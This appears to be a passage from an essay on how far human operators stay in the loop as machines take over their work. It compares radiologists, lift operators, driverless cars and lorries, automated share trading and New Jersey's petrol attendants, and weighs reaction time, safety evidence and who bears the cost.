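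Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. He said in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiologists account for less than 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would not close a projected $1.2 billion deficit. But 1% of that budget is $92 million a year, and a hospital chief could still want to save part of that. Brunner's better argument was that trial lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist the change in the rules.

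Seth, a radiologist who works for a company that sells AI to other radiologists, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that removing the radiologist also removes the person clearly responsible for a mistake, because AI companies disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. These disclaimers are an obstacle to replacing radiologists today, but Digital Diagnostics has shown that a company can accept that responsibility when the task is narrow enough.

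### Every image, or only some

American radiologists still decide on every scan, much as a Victoria line driver decides at every station, so they have not settled at a middle level of delegation. Better software has not made their decisions less frequent. Rules on payment, approval and mammography keep radiologists in this role, and malpractice insurance is a further barrier to delegation. The software's poor performance in hospitals used to be reason enough to keep them deciding on every scan, but it is becoming a weak reason for normal chest X-rays and mammograms.

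These rules do little to protect the quality of the reading. If an AI draft cuts the time to read a scan from three minutes to 30 seconds, the radiologist can sign six times as many reports and collect the fee for each. Under the usual payment rules, she and her hospital would both gain.

The American College of Radiology wants the main users of clinical AI to be qualified to do the same job without it. Such a rule would keep radiologists in charge of AI readings even if AI became far better at the job than they are. The college is also starting an accreditation scheme for how radiology departments choose, run and monitor AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The scheme oversees the whole system, and a department could eventually use it to argue that its radiologists should read fewer images.

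Where humans no longer read every image, each case is handled either entirely by the AI or entirely by a doctor. A person still chooses the cut-off between the two groups, but that one decision covers all the patients, as in Utah's prescription pilots. If American payment rules changed, routine screening would probably divide in the same way, with radiologists still reading the images that the AI did not clear.

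## Jobs where the human operator was removed, or kept only by law

Pilots and radiologists have kept their jobs alongside capable machines, but anyone who studied only those jobs would overestimate how long such arrangements last. Lift operators have almost disappeared, and thousands of taxis now run without drivers. Petrol-station attendants in New Jersey still have jobs because state law bans motorists from filling their own tanks.

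### Lift operators

Early lifts needed an operator to control the speed, stop level with the floor by eye and open the doors. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces push-button lifts that passengers could work to the 1890s. These were slow and answered one call at a time, so they suited private houses and small apartment buildings.

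In 1925, engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on faster lifts that could collect several passengers on one trip. One design had no operator, while another kept one to press the floor buttons, close the doors and start the car, and the machinery determined where to stop. That job was much like a Victoria line train driver's today. Gray also describes a compromise in which operators worked only during rush hours. Otis estimated in 1927 that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year.

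Most large buildings kept their operators for another 25 years or more. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, attributes this to fear. Gray told him that people walked into the first automatic lifts, looked around and walked straight out to find the operator. Henn dates the invention to 1900 and says the public took more than 50 years to accept it.

Fear can't explain the whole delay, because a full replacement for the operator in a busy office tower was still quite new when operators began to disappear. Passengers in the automatic lifts of the 1920s had to open and close the doors by hand, and Gray suspects that powered doors seemed unsafe without an operator. The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, though he must mean the first modern one. New York had 35,000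 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

Strikes gave owners another reason to automate. In September 1945, 15,000 operators, doormen and other building workers in New York stopped work for most of a week. *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) reports that over 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled around the streets, at an estimated cost of $100 million, and that an arbitrator then gave the strikers favourable terms. Henn's claim that owners demanded a change after the strike is plausible, but the 1950 figure shows that most operators kept their jobs until better lifts were available.

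Manufacturers then tried to persuade passengers to ride without an operator. They added an emergency stop button and a telephone, and their advertisements showed children and grandmothers riding alone. In 1954, Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice that told people to press a button. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker report from that year saying that owners would keep operators in automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Those operators reassured passengers but had little effect on how the lift ran.

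Operators had also done other work, and some of it still had to be done after they were gone. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (New York Supreme Court, 1957), a Park Avenue landlord wanted to automate two lifts. New York State's rent administrator agreed on condition that the landlord keep an extra attendant in the lobby, and the judge upheld the condition because operators had screened visitors, sorted mail and helped infirm tenants. Elsewhere, equipment took over the security work. By 1963 some buildings had cameras in their lifts, and New York law requires a mirror in self-service lifts in apartment buildings so that people can see who is inside before entering.

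The savings were large enough to pay for expensive new machinery. The plan for the Empire State Building was to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 of its 100 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies a saving of about $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed.

Automation rarely eliminates an occupation entirely. According to Charter, the economist James Bessen looked at 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation can survive after people stop doing its central task, as share trading did.

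### The driver who must be ready to take over

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
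| 4 | Drives by itself within a limited area or set of conditions | Need not be in the car |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing |

Level 3 is in the middle of the driving automation scale, but it differs from the middle level of delegation, where a person such as the payroll manager approves a plan before the agent starts. A Level 3 driver approves nothing and waits to take over in an emergency or when the motorway ends.

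International rules for Level 3 systems generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond. In that time a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 264 metres at 95 km/h. The manufacturer therefore has to build a car that can deal with almost anything for ten seconds and then stop safely if the driver has fallen asleep. This takes much of the work of building a Level 4 car, even though the driver of a Level 3 car isn't allowed to sleep.

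Google ran into the problem around 2013, when it let employees try a system that drove on motorways under their supervision. Cameras showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, said in 2017 that the employees found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company dropped the idea and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

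Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States from late 2023. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had dropped it for the time being. According to Carscoops, the system worked at up to 60 km/h in the United States and 95 km/h in Germany, so American owners could use it mainly in traffic jams. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers.

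Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with an advanced Level 2 system, in which the driver has to watch the road. WardsAuto reports that the company is also working on a Level 4 taxi and a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, so it has not abandoned Level 3. The withdrawal of one slow, expensive product is weak evidence that nobody can make Level 3 work. According to *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026), companies developing driverless lorries want to avoid settling at Level 3. A haulier would still have to pay a standby driver for the whole journey, so it would save very little.

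### From the driver's seat to an office

Waymo's driverless taxis were operating in ten US metropolitan areas by September 2026, Fong reports. Their mistakes are easy to see and often make the news. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes one that tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March and another that drove into floodwater in April. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after the flood incident. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is working on rules for how such cars must behave. Both the recall and the planned rules are ways to improve the software without putting a driver back in the car.

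One company, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, did have to bring drivers back. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. When Cruise resumed testing in other states in 2024, it put drivers behind the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, so the accident removed a competitor but did not bring drivers back across the industry.

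Waymo's cars still get help from remote human assistants. When a car's software cannot determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends a question and camera images to an assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The assistant does not steer, and the car does not have to follow the suggestion. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. An Otis supervisor patented a similar system for lifts in 1952. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his plan for an operator who would watch several lifts on television screens, ask passengers where they were going and dispatch each lift.

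Remote assistance is closer to the middle level of delegation than Level 3 is. The person helps choose the approach and the software carries it out, and the car can usually wait safely for an answer. But the software triggers the requests for help, so the assistant can't correct a mistake that the software hasn't detected. For example, the software in the taxi that drove into floodwater may have registered no more uncertainty than it would on a dry road.

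This arrangement also depends on cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that some blocked junctions while they waited. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need over 21 minutes to answer them all.

### Insurance claims without a driver

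Insurers can compare Waymo with human drivers because both produce claims that are easy to count. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared all the liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covers over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. They adjusted for where the cars were driven. Human Progress gives the counts, and Waymo (2024) adds a comparison with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically.

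| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

There were only two injury claims, both still open at the time. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, and even 72% would be a great improvement. Waymo (2023) had reported no injury claims in an earlier study of 3.8 million miles. Neither study covered enough miles to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would probably have caused no deaths over this distance.

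Waymo helped produce the study and chose where its cars would drive, although Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid. Liability claims also leave out crashes that nobody blamed on the car. Correcting for these weaknesses could shrink the gap but seems unlikely to close it.

Suppose an injury claim costs an insurer $25,000 and a property claim $6,000. Claims would then cost 4.4 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.4 cents for Waymo. For a taxi that covers 50,000 miles a year, the difference is about $2,000, which is small compared with a driver's wages. It would matter more to a private car owner, who has no driver's wages to save. At 12,500 miles a year, she might have to pay $500 more for insurance to drive herself. An insurer with such data could charge extra for human control, whereas malpractice insurers in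 radiology cover a reading only if a doctor has reviewed it.

The study compared Waymo's software with people driving, so it doesn't show whether an attentive supervisor would make the software safer. Testing that would require insurance claims from the same cars with and without a person at the wheel. Insurers of AI agents that do office work are even further from an answer, because they have no unit like the mile for comparing an agent's work with a person's.

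### Laws that keep a person in the lorry

California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained person in heavy driverless lorries, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Until April 2026, the state's regulations were stricter than the bills, because they did not allow companies to test driverless lorries at all. By August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies allowed to test heavy lorries under new regulations, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The Teamsters, the main lorry drivers' union, sued the state over those regulations the same month.

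*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes states writing their own rules in the absence of federal ones. Arizona and Texas have welcomed driverless lorries. Fong reports that Congress is considering a transport bill that would override state laws on these lorries. If it passed, states could lose the power to require a driver. In October, federal regulators also proposed dropping requirements for manual controls that driverless vehicles do not need, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

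A rule can also unintentionally keep a person in a vehicle. US regulations required the driver of a stopped lorry to put warning triangles on the road behind it, which a lorry can't do by itself. One technology company called this requirement the "one thing standing in [autonomous trucks'] way from being truly driverless." Regulators recently allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead. The rule was easy to replace once a device could do the same thing, because nobody had written it to protect drivers' jobs.

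A company may also put a person back in the cab when no law requires it. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the manufacturer of the lorries, asked it to. Paccar may have worried about its own liability or reputation. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety, and the observer did not drive.

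### Share trading

People used to carry out most trades on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. In January 2005, the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order and handled 79% of the trading in the stocks it listed. By October 2009, after it had automated most trading, it took 0.7 seconds, but its share of trading had fallen to 25%, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Faster electronic rivals had taken much of the rest, with some help from new rules that favoured automated prices. An exchange that insisted on human execution would probably have lost even more.

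People still decide how much to buy or sell, choose the software and set its limits. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. As other programs resold the contracts to one another, volume rose and the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within the hour, in what became known as the flash crash.

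The human plan had no price limit, and nobody watching individual trades could have added one in time. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market stopped the fall there. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares so people could step in, but orders could still go to exchanges that had not slowed down. Some shares traded for a cent. Regulators responded with automatic pauses that apply to a share on every exchange at once.

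Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012 is a harder test, because its staff had a chance to prevent it. A technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, leaving an old program there ready to run. Before trading began, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error, but the company had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

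Knight nearly collapsed and a rival soon took it over, yet brokers did not go back to manual trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits that block bad orders before they reach the market. The same rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, so a person remains responsible, but software does the checking between certifications.

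Human traders may still have been useful. When Covid closed the New York Stock Exchange floor in March 2020, electronic trading continued without it. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch found, in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, that trading costs and volatility then rose for the affected shares relative to others. People can lose most of the work even when they improve results, if customers care more about speed.

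### Petrol pumps

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949. The official reason was safety, but econlife (2024) repeats a different story, in which a station owner let drivers fill their own tanks and charged 18.9 cents a gallon instead of the usual 21.9, and his competitors persuaded the legislature to stop him. If that story is true, the law was a response to cost pressure from the start, since it banned the practice that let him undercut other stations.

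Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states that banned self-service gasoline in 1968 and two, New Jersey and Oregon, by 1992. Oregon allowed self-service in its less populated counties in 2018 and statewide in August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). New Jersey's ban was still in force in April 2026, according to econlife (2026).

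Oregon's change in 2018 made it possible to measure the cost of an attendant. Melo (2023), in *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*, used daily prices from 2016 to 2019 to compare counties that gained self-service with those that did not, before and after the change, controlling for unemployment, poverty and income. Self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) had earlier estimated 3 to 5 cents from a simple comparison with Washington State.

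Melo's figure comes to about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, or 53 cents for a 12-gallon tank. The cost in New Jersey could be higher, since wages are higher there than in rural Oregon. But drivers pay it in small amounts and get a service they notice, especially on a cold day. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone pump their petrol. The Conversation reports that Phil Murphy, then governor, called trying to reverse the ban "political suicide" in 2019.

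The ban on self-service gas has lasted 77 years, even though drivers in other states fill their own tanks safely. This shows that a law can keep a human operator in place long after the safety argument for it has weakened, and that voters may like the result. The ban is weak evidence of how well attendants do the job, because hardly anyone relies on them to catch mistakes.

### Why the outcomes differed

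| Job | Time for a person to react | Evidence that the machine is as safe | Who pays for the person | Can rivals avoid the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | Little needed, since the lift can stop itself | Decades of use in smaller buildings | The landlord, and tenants through rent | Yes, by installing automatic lifts |
| Level 3 driver | About ten seconds | Little | The car's owner, in attention | Yes, with Level 2 or Level 4 |
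| Taxi driver | Often under a second | Strong for injuries, weak for deaths | The taxi company and passengers | Yes, where the state gives permits |
| Share trader | Thousandths of a second | Mixed | The broker and investors | Yes, by using a faster exchange |
| Petrol attendant | Plenty | Decades of self-service elsewhere | Motorists, at about 4 cents a gallon | Only across the state border |

The time available to react mostly determines what role a person can have. Nobody can review a trade that takes a thousandth of a second, so people now set limits in advance. A remote assistant can help a driverless taxi that has stopped, but not one about to hit a pedestrian. Payroll and most office work leave hours or days to correct a plan, so human review is much more practical there than on the road.

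Where the law allowed companies to remove the human operator, evidence that automation was as safe made this easier, but companies did not always wait for that evidence. Exchanges automated because traders wanted speed, and no regulator first asked them to prove that computers would be as safe as people. Airlines cannot remove the second pilot from the cockpit without such proof. In New Jersey, plenty of evidence has made no difference because the legislature has not acted on it.

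The size of the cost matters, and so does who notices it. A motorist hardly notices 53 cents, but the Empire State Building's owners could see the wages of 65 operators in their accounts. Customers would similarly notice if a human check doubled the price of a payroll program. They could also buy one from another state or country, whereas most motorists will not drive to Pennsylvania to save 53 cents.
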